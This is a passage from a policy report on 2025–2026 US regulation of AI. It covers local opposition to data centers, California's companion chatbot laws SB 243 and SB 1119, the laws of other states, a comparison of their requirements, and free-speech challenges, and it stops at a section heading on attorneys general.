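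*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a count by Relae in which community opposition stopped 16 data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and ruled out four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. In Minneapolis, a developer dropped a plan to buy a former newspaper printing plant after a public backlash.

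Larger totals usually include delayed projects as well as blocked ones. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* reports that the same tracker counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter.

Relae put the investment stopped in the third quarter at $64 billion. The 16 projects would have used roughly 3,000 MW if they were as large on average as those canceled in 2025, or roughly 6,400 MW if they cost as much per megawatt as the Janesville proposal.

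BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, forecasts that American data centers will need 106,000 MW by 2035. The cancellations of 2025 equal about 4% of that. A full year at the third quarter's pace would equal between about 11% and 25%, which no longer looks negligible. However, developers often explore several sites for one project and drop many proposals for other reasons, so a local refusal does not necessarily reduce the total capacity built.

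Local opposition is one of several causes of construction delays. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) also lists limited power and shortages of grid equipment. It cites a report by the data firm Sightline Climate, which found that up to 11,000 MW of the capacity that developers worldwide planned to open in 2026 showed no signs of construction as of February that year.

### Slowing construction or moving it

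The Seattle Times article argues that the city's moratorium won't stop AI because "data centers will rise in counties that want them". Its example is Quincy, a farming town in central Washington that has attracted data centers with cheap hydropower for two decades. Taxes on the data centers helped Quincy build a high school, a hospital and a fire station while residents' property tax rates fell by about 70%. The article also cites a Brookings study of 93 counties, in which private employment rose by 4% to 5% in the five to six years after a county's first large data center arrived. Places with few other economic prospects therefore have good reason to accept data centers.

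Developers look for other sites when a town opposes a data center. Microsoft dropped a plan for one in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the region. Training is especially easy to move because no users are waiting for answers, while distance from users matters somewhat more for a finished model that must respond quickly.

Moving still takes time because the developer has to find land, negotiate with another utility and apply for permits again, and a large power connection can take years. A refusal can therefore slow one project even if the company eventually builds the same capacity. The effect on frontier AI depends on whether the developer can rent chips elsewhere in the meantime. The largest companies usually have several sites under way, and Fortune found in May that they were increasing their spending on data centers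 despite the opposition. None of the project counts links a cancellation to a delayed model.

The relocation argument also assumes that enough places will keep accepting data centers. Data Center Watch found active opposition groups in 49 states by March 2026, and legislators had proposed statewide moratoriums in 14. Maine's governor vetoed one, but her elected successor, Hannah Pingree, and Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, have both called for a pause. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa of Texas called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. A developer refused by one town can build in another county, but statewide pauses in Texas and Georgia, where companies are building on a huge scale, would be much harder to avoid.

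## California's companion chatbot law

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) sets rules for how companion chatbots behave. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The day he signed it, he also vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that could have kept minors from using many chatbots. Legislators, OpenAI and children's groups then negotiated for most of a year over what should come next, and in September 2026 Newsom signed a second law that replaces part of SB 243.

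### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to "operators", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. A frontier developer that runs such a platform is therefore responsible for it, whereas New York City's hiring law makes the employer responsible for the hiring tools it uses.

Some of the duties apply to every user. If a chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is AI. The operator may not let the chatbot interact with users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or crisis text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol online and warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

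If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must remind the minor that the chatbot is not human and suggest taking a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Sexual role-play in text might not violate that rule. An operator that never asks users their age may not "know" that any of them are minors.

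From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data. They must describe their protocols and state how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The referral counts will be hard to interpret because operators are not allowed to include anything else in the reports, such as the number of users. A company with 50,000 referrals might have more distressed users than one with 5,000, more users altogether, or software that detects distress more readily.

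SB 243 relies on a private right of action and names no agency to punish violations. Plaintiffs can seek a court order, attorney's fees, and damages equal to their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum helps plaintiffs because the harm from a missed reminder is hard to price.

In July 2025, the bill still required regular third-party audits with published summaries, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. The audits would have given outsiders a better way to check compliance. The bill also restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can keep people coming back as a slot machine does. The final law has neither provision.

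TechNet, a technology industry group, argued in 2026 that legislators had "no empirical record" for judging whether SB 243 worked. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill, quotes the group's letter. TechNet was opposing further rules, but the first official figures were indeed still a year away.

### Three products under one definition

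SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language, "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a chatbot can qualify even if its maker did not design it as a companion.

A role-play app such as Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters, clearly counts as a companion chatbot under California's law. Companies market such apps for friendship, romance or mentoring. The law excludes video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or sex.

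A general assistant such as ChatGPT probably counts as a companion chatbot too, because it can speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier conversations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can be companion chatbots, and TechNet objected that the definition covers general-purpose systems. Since the bill's supporters and opponents read it the same way, a company would be unwise to rely on a different reading, although the courts will ultimately decide.

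The law excludes bots "used only for" productivity or a few similar purposes. That probably does not cover the ChatGPT consumer app, even if people mostly use it for work and study. If a bot falls outside the exclusions, its purpose does not determine whether the law applies, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. A version of ChatGPT that a company uses only for internal research would probably be exempt, even if it ran on the same model as the consumer app.

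A shop's customer service bot is exempt if it only tracks parcels and handles returns. The exemption is less certain if the shop's website bot runs on a general-purpose model and will also discuss a customer's loneliness. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned businesses before the signing that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. The shop could argue that it provides the bot only for customer service, while a plaintiff could argue that customers use it for more. Limiting the bot to questions about orders would avoid the dispute.

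### The veto of AB 1064

SB 243 lets a company offer a companion chatbot to minors as long as it follows certain procedures. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have prohibited offering one to children if it was foreseeably capable of specified harms. These included encouraging self-harm or violence and engaging in sexually explicit interactions, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The Senate had removed several provisions that drew opposition and limited the bill to the worst behaviors.

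Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 conversations with distressed teenagers and its chatbot encourages self-harm in three of them. The developer could still offer the chatbot to teenagers under SB 243 if it had the required protocol and met its other duties. Under AB 1064, the three failures would have been strong evidence that the chatbot was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, and the developer might have had to exclude minors.

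Industry groups campaigned hard against the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) led a coalition that asked Newsom to veto it, objecting to vague definitions and "unreasonable knowledge standards". A group that Google, Apple and Amazon help fund argued that the definition would cover almost any AI tool. The American Innovators Network, a startup lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz helped organize, emphasized that argument in its advertisements, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. The network spent more than $50,000 in three months.

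Newsom called the interactions that AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent" but said the bill's restrictions were so broad that they could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products. According to PYMNTS, he also wrote that the state could not prepare young people for a future full of AI by keeping them from using it. He promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

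The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by the technology industry in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Bauer-Kahan was more conciliatory and said she was open to talks about a bill that struck the right balance, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reported that TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked the governor.

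Newsom's prediction was plausible, because no developer can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never produce a harmful answer. The bill's supporters saw this as a reason to keep such a model away from children until the developer had made it safe. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the risk in the meantime should fall on teenagers who might get dangerous advice or on those who would lose a useful tool.

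### The ballot measures

In California, citizens and companies can propose laws directly to voters. Common Sense Media and OpenAI each proposed a ballot measure on children and AI, then replaced them with a joint one on January 9, 2026. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* described the partnership as a surprise because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before.

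The joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, would have required companies to estimate users' ages and given parents control over their children's use of AI. Common Sense Media (2026) promised the act would also ban advertising aimed at children and stop chatbots from simulating romance or encouraging emotional dependence.

In March a coalition of other advocates published an open letter against OpenAI "writing its own regulations", and the charity Children Now found "numerous loopholes" in the ballot measure and serious limits on its enforcement. Business groups did not want a ballot measure either. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) argued that initiatives limit input from legislators and interested groups. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the campaign on hold.

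The measure still influenced the law through two parallel bills, AB 2023 in the Assembly and SB 1119 in the Senate, which built on its framework of age checks, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy rules and audits. Along with Common Sense Media, which says it wrote the joint measure, a frontier developer thus helped shape the rules that the developer would have to follow.

### How the 2026 bills changed

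AB 2023, by Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, passed the Assembly 66-8 in May. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) shows that the Senate set it aside on August 30 at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, who had written SB 243. Padilla's SB 1119, which Bauer-Kahan and Wicks coauthored, went forward instead. It passed the Senate 39-0 and the Assembly 64-4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, and Newsom signed it on September 10. It is officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

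The new law deals with SB 243's "knows" problem by requiring operators to determine users' ages. Operators will rely mainly on a signal from the user's phone or computer, where a parent can enter the child's age bracket. An operator that does not determine ages must give every user the protections for children. From July 2027, those protections include default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change.

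SB 1119 changed substantially in its last two months. The table compares the June 25 version, which the Assembly committee analyzed, with the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | June 25 version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents | Within 12 hours by default, if a child with a linked account faces a substantial risk of harm | For a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, notify a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line |
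| Memory of earlier chats | Off unless a parent consents | Off by default, except for users aged 16 or 17 if the operator has safeguards |
| Push notifications | Off at certain hours | Off by default |
| Risk assessments | Every year | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Outside audits | Every year, under rules from the attorney general | First due by 2029, then every two years; companies with revenue under $500 million exempt until 2032 |
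| Simulated romance | No specific ban | Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent it |
| Punitive damages | Available to prosecutors and families | Not included |

Many of the changes match what industry had requested. CalChamber's coalition had objected to the audits, annual assessments and punitive damages. It had also called a ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers too subjective and asked for rules about specific conduct. The final law instead restricts praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is still open to interpretation. The exemption for smaller companies partly addresses the American Innovators Network's complaint about costs for startups. But industry was not the only source of pressure. Oakland Privacy, which wanted a stronger bill overall, had also asked for audits every two years.

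Children's advocates gained some provisions too. A teachers' union had asked for a ban on simulating intimacy, affection or friendship with children, and the committee suggested that Padilla consider such requests. The final law requires measures to prevent chatbots from expressing romantic interest, claiming a special relationship with a child or encouraging reliance on them for emotional support, but it does not ban simulated friendship. It also kept the time limits, although TechNet had objected that they would apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for school work.

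When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a child, the statute lets operators connect the child to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. They must notify a parent, if practicable, once they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Some coverage implied stronger rules. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reported that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

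Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue only for actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

TechNet had also complained that the bill duplicated SB 243's rules for minors. The final version deletes those rules, but most of their replacements do not start until July 1, 2027. If the deletion takes effect on January 1, as is usual for California laws, then for six months neither law will specifically require operators to remind minors to take breaks or to limit sexual content. The suicide protocol will stay in force during that time.

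A free-speech challenge could also weaken the new law. The American Innovators Network argued that the sycophancy rule in the June version might violate the First Amendment. The committee's staff thought the law could restrict a chatbot's words because a language model generates them without a person choosing the message. They cited a Florida judge who rejected Character.AI's free-speech defense in a lawsuit over a teenager's death. That case settled, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The staff also acknowledged that limits on AI can violate the rights of people who use it or carefully craft its output.

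### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI opposed AB 1064 but publicly supported SB 1119, including the independent audits that TechNet had fought. In its letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the company praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory", which it considers important for safety and learning. The June version of the bill would have required chatbots to forget a 17-year-old's conversations unless a parent consented, so the final version was much better for OpenAI on that point.

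The letter is dated August 28, the day legislators amended the bill to narrow families' ability to sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety* summarizes a Politico report that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to speak with Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly. It is unclear whether Altman's effort was connected to the amendments.

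Google and Meta are connected to the debate mainly through trade groups, whose members may not all share the group's position. In July, TechNet opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it. OpenAI, which Tech Policy Press had listed as a TechNet member, endorsed the amended bill in August.

### A ban on chatbots in toys

Newsom signed SB 867, another Padilla bill, on the same day as SB 1119. SB 867 bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot. The ban lasts until January 1, 2031, to give the state time to develop safety rules. A toy is a physical product for play by children under 16, according to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). The version the Senate first passed covered products for anyone under 18, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*.

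The California Legislature's *SB 867* lists Children Now as the bill's sponsor and the California Retailers Association among its opponents. The Assembly passed the bill 74-1. It restricts toy makers and shops but not the developer whose model generates the toy's replies to the child. A developer could lose some business from toy companies, but a teenager could still use the same model in an app.

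### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, less than two weeks before SB 1119 passed, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically applies extra protections to users who give an age from 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. OpenAI may have been preparing for the law, but it was also facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. The company had added parental controls and age prediction over the previous year (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*).

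California's time limits will provide a clearer test. OpenAI's letter describes quiet hours, study hours and break reminders, but no limit of one hour per session or two hours per day. If ChatGPT introduces those limits for teenagers around July 2027, the California law will be the obvious cause, and any extension of them outside California will be spillover.

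## Companion chatbot laws in other states

New York's legislature put rules for companion chatbots into the state budget in May 2025, five months before Newsom signed California's SB 243. The rules took effect that November. Ten more states had passed laws by July 2026, often reusing wording from New York, California or one another. A company that offers one chatbot nationwide now has to work out whether a single design can satisfy all of these laws.

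### From one state to twelve

New York's first companion chatbot law requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, according to its text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). Operators must also tell every user, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. The law has no separate rules for minors, although BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) reports that legislators worried about minors becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul reminded AI companies of their new duties in an open letter when the law took effect.

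Oregon and Washington enacted companion chatbot laws in March 2026, effective January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Idaho and Nebraska followed within weeks. Many of the votes were lopsided. Oregon's House passed its bill 52-0, according to Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* (2026), and all 49 Nebraska legislators voted for theirs. Republican and Democratic states both had little reason to fear federal preemption, because the Trump administration had asked Congress not to override state child safety laws, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

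Twelve states have enacted companion chatbot laws. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists eleven: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Hawaii became the twelfth by July 2026, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reported that twelve states had enacted such laws in the first half of 2026, but it named only eleven, the same ones *Chatbot laws* lists, and California and New York had passed their first laws in 2025. Both states have since added second laws.

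The total also depends on what counts as a companion chatbot law. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Tennessee bars AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. According to the ABA Journal, Texas prohibits using AI to encourage self-harm or violence, and New Hampshire made it child endangerment for a chatbot to encourage a child to commit such acts. These laws restrict some of the same behavior as companion chatbot laws but do not single out companion chatbots.

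Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker the advocacy group last updated on June 23, lists about 50 bills that failed in 2026 and 11 that were enacted. It classifies seven of the enacted laws as protecting minors from "extreme harms" and only Washington's as protecting them from "manipulative features" in general. These labels are rough, since Oregon's law is in the first group but also forbids a chatbot from making a minor feel guilty for leaving.

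Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed a chatbot bill, HB 2311, in mid-2026. Neither MultiState nor Public Citizen gives her reasons. Google had supported the bill, and some safety advocates had criticized it for protecting only minors with accounts. Hobbs might have wanted a stronger bill, a weaker one or none, so the veto is poor evidence for any side.

New York's second law goes much further than its first. From January 1, 2027, it will forbid operators to offer minors a chatbot with any of 12 "unsafe" features, including flattery and the expression of personal opinions. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that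 the Assembly passed it unanimously despite significant opposition from technology and business groups. Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, during her reelection campaign.

### Who wrote the text

Most of the laws in the table below base their definition of a companion chatbot on New York's or California's. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) uses the same three features as New York's first law: a companion remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted emotional questions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) starts from California's definition but drops the condition that the chatbot be capable of meeting a user's social needs. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* notes that both states also require operators to publish their annual report online, rather than submit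 it to a state agency as California does.

The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) and the chatbot provisions of the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) match almost word for word. To protect minors, both restrict claims that the chatbot is human or sentient, simulated emotional dependence, romantic or sexual innuendo, and role-played romance between an adult and a minor. Oregon's law lists the same four kinds of statement in the same order. Idaho and Nebraska also ban rewards at unpredictable intervals, a ban that California's legislators had cut from SB 243.

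Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* identified bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely resembled Oregon's but were easier on companies. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots that are features of another service, an exemption that could cover some Meta and Google products. The bills also limited lawsuits by users and narrowed when a company must treat someone as a minor. Sam Hiner, of the Young People's Alliance, warned that such laws would let legislators feel they had fixed the problem while leaving children unprotected.

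Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Google did not respond to Transformer's questions about its role in shaping the legislation. A lobbyist for the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". This shows that Google influenced the debate, but not that it wrote the shared text. Oregon may not have been the original source either, since a Nebraska committee heard that state's bill on February 9, about a month before Oregon's legislature finished voting.

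At that hearing, a Google representative testified in favor and nobody testified against, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026). By March the bill seemed likely to die in committee, but legislators attached it to a bill on farm data privacy, and it passed. Idaho's and Nebraska's laws both protect a model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot uses the model and breaks the rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell models to other companies as well as running their own chatbots, so this provision may benefit them more than any other.

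Advocates have published bills openly labeled as models. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) reuses language from existing laws and bills where possible and is meant to survive a constitutional challenge. More than 70 organizations endorsed the approach, according to EPIC (2026), one of the three groups behind it. *Model Legislation*, from the conservative think tank EPPC, would require age verification but cover only companion chatbots, not general-purpose ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act Model Bill One Pager* (2026) proposes independent safety testing before release and a ban on training models on minors' conversations. It came out in July, too late for most of the year's legislative sessions, and none of the six statutes below requires such testing.

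### Six statutes compared

The table covers six statutes from five states. New York has two, and both will apply because the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) expressly leaves the first law in force. Idaho and Nebraska share a column.

| | New York, 2025 | New York, 2026 | Washington | Oregon | Idaho and Nebraska |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 |
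| Products covered | AI designed to simulate a relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language | AI that gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship | AI with the same three features as in New York's 2025 law | Public services that primarily simulate human conversation |
| When the company must treat a user as a minor | No separate rules for minors | Unless an age check indicates the user is an adult | If it knows, or if the chatbot is directed to minors | If it knows or has reason to believe | If it has actual knowledge or reasonable certainty |
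| Reminder that the chatbot is AI | Every three hours, for all users | None added | Every three hours; hourly for minors | Every three hours for minors, with a suggestion to take a break | Every three hours for minors, or a permanent notice on screen |
| Romance and manipulation | No limits | For minors, no simulated relationships, flattery, personal opinions or unprompted emotional questions | For minors, no simulated romance and no other manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship | For minors, no simulated romance or dependence, no rewards to prolong use, no guilt about leaving | For minors, no simulated romance or dependence, no unpredictable rewards |
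| Crisis protocol | Detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm; refer to crisis services | None added, but bans promoting suicide or self-harm to minors | Also covers eating disorders; operator must publish referral counts | Evidence-based detection; further help if the user continues to express such thoughts; operator must publish referral counts | Refer users to crisis services; only Nebraska's explicitly covers self-harm |
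| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general and injured users | Injured users | Attorney general |
| Penalties | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus other remedies | Those in the state's Consumer Protection Act | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | $1,000 per violation, generally capped at $500,000 per operator |

Under Oregon's law and New York's first, a system counts as a companion only if it has all three features. A company could therefore try to avoid both laws by stopping its chatbot from asking unprompted emotional questions. That would remove one feature legislators worry about, but it could also exempt the company from the crisis protocol requirement. New York's second law closes this gap for minors because it covers almost any conversational AI. It exempts customer service and research tools only if they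 cannot discuss anything else.

Some of the penalties would also matter more to a large company than others. Suppose a chatbot failed to give a required notice to 10,000 minors. In Idaho, the civil penalties would reach the cap after 500 violations, though the state could seek actual damages if they were higher. In Oregon, the minimum damages would come to $10 million if all 10,000 sued and showed an injury, but an injury from a missed notice would be difficult to prove. New York's attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and losing a model would cost a frontier developer far more than a fine.

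### One chatbot for a 16-year-old in every state

*A View from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes a "rapidly emerging patchwork" of chatbot laws. The table supports that description, but some differences between laws are harder to comply with than others. Some rules are additive, meaning one product can satisfy them all by meeting the strictest. For example, a chatbot that gives Washington's hourly reminder also satisfies Nebraska's three-hour rule. Rules conflict when one requires what another forbids, so no single product can satisfy both. Two states' rules would conflict if one required a chatbot to remember a child's earlier mention of suicide and the other required it to forget.

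Suppose a company runs a general-purpose assistant that remembers past conversations. It wants to offer the same product to 16-year-old users in California, Idaho, Nebraska, New York, Oregon and Washington in July 2027, when the main provisions of all these laws will be in force.

The company has to find out that the six users are 16. New York has the strictest rule on this. An operator there can accept a user's claim to be under 18, but not an unsupported claim to be an adult. It must offer at least two ways of checking age, including one that does not use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. The age signal that will come from a user's phone under California law might count as one of them. Oregon's standard is "reason to believe" that a user is a minor and Idaho's is "reasonable certainty", but the difference does not matter once the company has established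 that all six users are minors.

Washington sets the schedule for reminders, requiring one at the start and one every hour. A 16-year-old who talked for two and a half hours would see three notices in Washington, while Nebraska would require only the first. California's default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day would end the conversation sooner. If the company adopts those limits everywhere, the later reminders will matter only to teenagers whose parents have relaxed the limits. The company could add Oregon's suggestion to take a break to every reminder with almost no extra work.

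New York's second law would determine most of the chatbot's personality. The chatbot could not imply that it was a friend, express feelings or opinions as its own, flatter the user, or ask about the user's emotions except in direct response to the user. Obeying these rules would also prevent most of the romance, guilt and emotional dependence that the other states restrict. The company would still have to remove unpredictable rewards and pleas to spend money on the relationship, and offer the privacy tools that Idaho and Nebraska require for minors and their parents.

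The company could use a single crisis protocol that covers eating disorders, as Washington requires, and uses evidence-based detection and offers further help, as Oregon requires. It would give users a link and contact details for the national 988 crisis line and publish the protocol on its website and in its app. It would also have to submit California's separate report to the state, but this would not change the product.

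### Where the rules come close to conflict

Deciding what the chatbot should remember between sessions is the hardest part of this design. New York's second law bars chatbots from using information about a minor's health or other personal matters from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before, with no exception for suicide prevention. Oregon requires operators to apply clinical expertise when a user "continues to express" suicidal thoughts after a referral, without specifying whether that includes later sessions.

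Suppose the 16-year-old mentions suicide on Monday, receives the crisis line's number and returns on Wednesday sounding hopeless. A counselor would probably want to connect the two conversations. In New York the chatbot could not do so, while in Oregon good clinical practice might call for it. The company could avoid this apparent conflict by giving the stronger Oregon response the first time a user expresses suicidal thoughts in any session, which would satisfy both rules without the chatbot remembering Monday's conversation. A teenager might still be less safe with a chatbot that cannot notice a slow decline.

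Age checks raise a similar tension with privacy. New York requires companies to delete the information they collect for an age check immediately afterward, except what they need to comply with New York or federal law. A company could presumably delete a selfie and keep the result. But if it followed New York's rule everywhere, it would have less evidence to defend itself when an Oregon family argued that it had reason to believe a user was a minor. The two laws still do not conflict, because Oregon's does not require the company to keep the selfie.

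The states' rules for this user therefore add up without conflicting, but following them all would be expensive. The company would have to run age checks, test its model against a dozen loosely defined prohibitions and accept that teenagers would spend less time with it. Adults would have to prove their age or use the teenagers' version. A student in Boise might lose a chatbot study partner that remembers which kinds of encouragement help, although Idaho's legislature did not forbid it. New York's rule against simulating a human character could stop the chatbot from playing Juliet while a student rehearses Romeo's lines.

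Critics of age rules also object to the age checks themselves. The Chamber of Progress told Transformer that a company cannot verify that a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive". New York's deletion rule reduces that harm but does not remove it, since users still have to hand over information. Ten months before the law was due to take effect, no state required upfront age checks for general access to AI, according to *State laws for AI chatbots* (2026) from AVPA, the age verification industry's trade association.

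### National design or state versions

It is too early to tell which approach most companies will take, because the strictest rules have not taken effect. The best early evidence is ChatGPT for Teens, which applies extra protections based on a user's stated or estimated age rather than where they live. That suggests OpenAI prefers a national product for teenagers, but the product launched before New York's second law existed and did not include California's time limits.

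Companies may well apply some rules nationwide and others only where they are required. Reminders and crisis protocols cost little, and a company that left them out in some states would look bad after a teenager's death there. New York's limits on memory and personality remove features that users like, so a company has a much stronger reason to apply those limits only in New York. The law makes this easier by exempting conversations with users who are physically outside the state. A New York teenager could then regain the features by traveling to New Jersey or using software that disguises their location.

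If chatbots stop flattering 16-year-olds in Ohio as well as in New York on January 1, 2027, New York's law will probably have changed how they behave outside the state. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that other states could also copy New York's or California's approach when their legislatures reconvene (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The more states that copied New York, the less a company would gain from keeping a separate version for that state.

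### Free speech challenges

The main rulings so far concern social media and other websites, so they bear only indirectly on companion chatbots, and their results are mixed. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Texas and approved age checks for pornography sites. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media, a decision Mike Masnick attacked on the blog Techdirt as a product of moral panic. But a court has blocked a Colorado measure requiring mental health warnings on social media, as Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes.

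NetChoice, a technology trade group, filed a similar suit against New York on November 13. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) argues on the group's behalf that the state cannot make websites deliver the state's warnings about social media. A company could make the same argument against a requirement that chatbots give reminders, but it would probably be weaker. Courts usually give states more room to require plain factual disclosures, and "you are talking to an AI" is harder to dispute than a warning about mental health.

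Another NetChoice suit could affect chatbots more directly. NetChoice is asking a court to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a law on social media feeds, on First Amendment grounds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The second chatbot law uses that act's rules on acceptable age checks. If a court blocked those rules, the chatbot law's own backup standard would apply, but companies could challenge that standard with the same arguments.

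New York's limits on what a chatbot can tell a minor look more vulnerable in court than its age checks. A ban on opinions or flattery restricts speech by its content, and Gluck told LaCasse that the law leaves unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The state could answer that software has no opinions to express and that the law regulates a product's design. If a court disagreed, it could strike down those bans and leave the rest of the law in force, including the ban on sexual content. Washington's narrower list of manipulative techniques would then be among the strictest standards that a chatbot offered nationwide had to meet.

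## State attorneys general, Character.AI and OpenAI

New York, Idaho and Nebraska rely on their attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, to enforce their new chatbot laws. Attorneys general have also used much older laws on consumer protection, public nuisance and charities against Character.AI, which runs a popular role-play app, and the frontier developer OpenAI. By December 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI, and 42 attorneys general had asked a bankruptcy court to reject Character.AI's plan to sell its users' conversations.

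### Legal powers that predate AI

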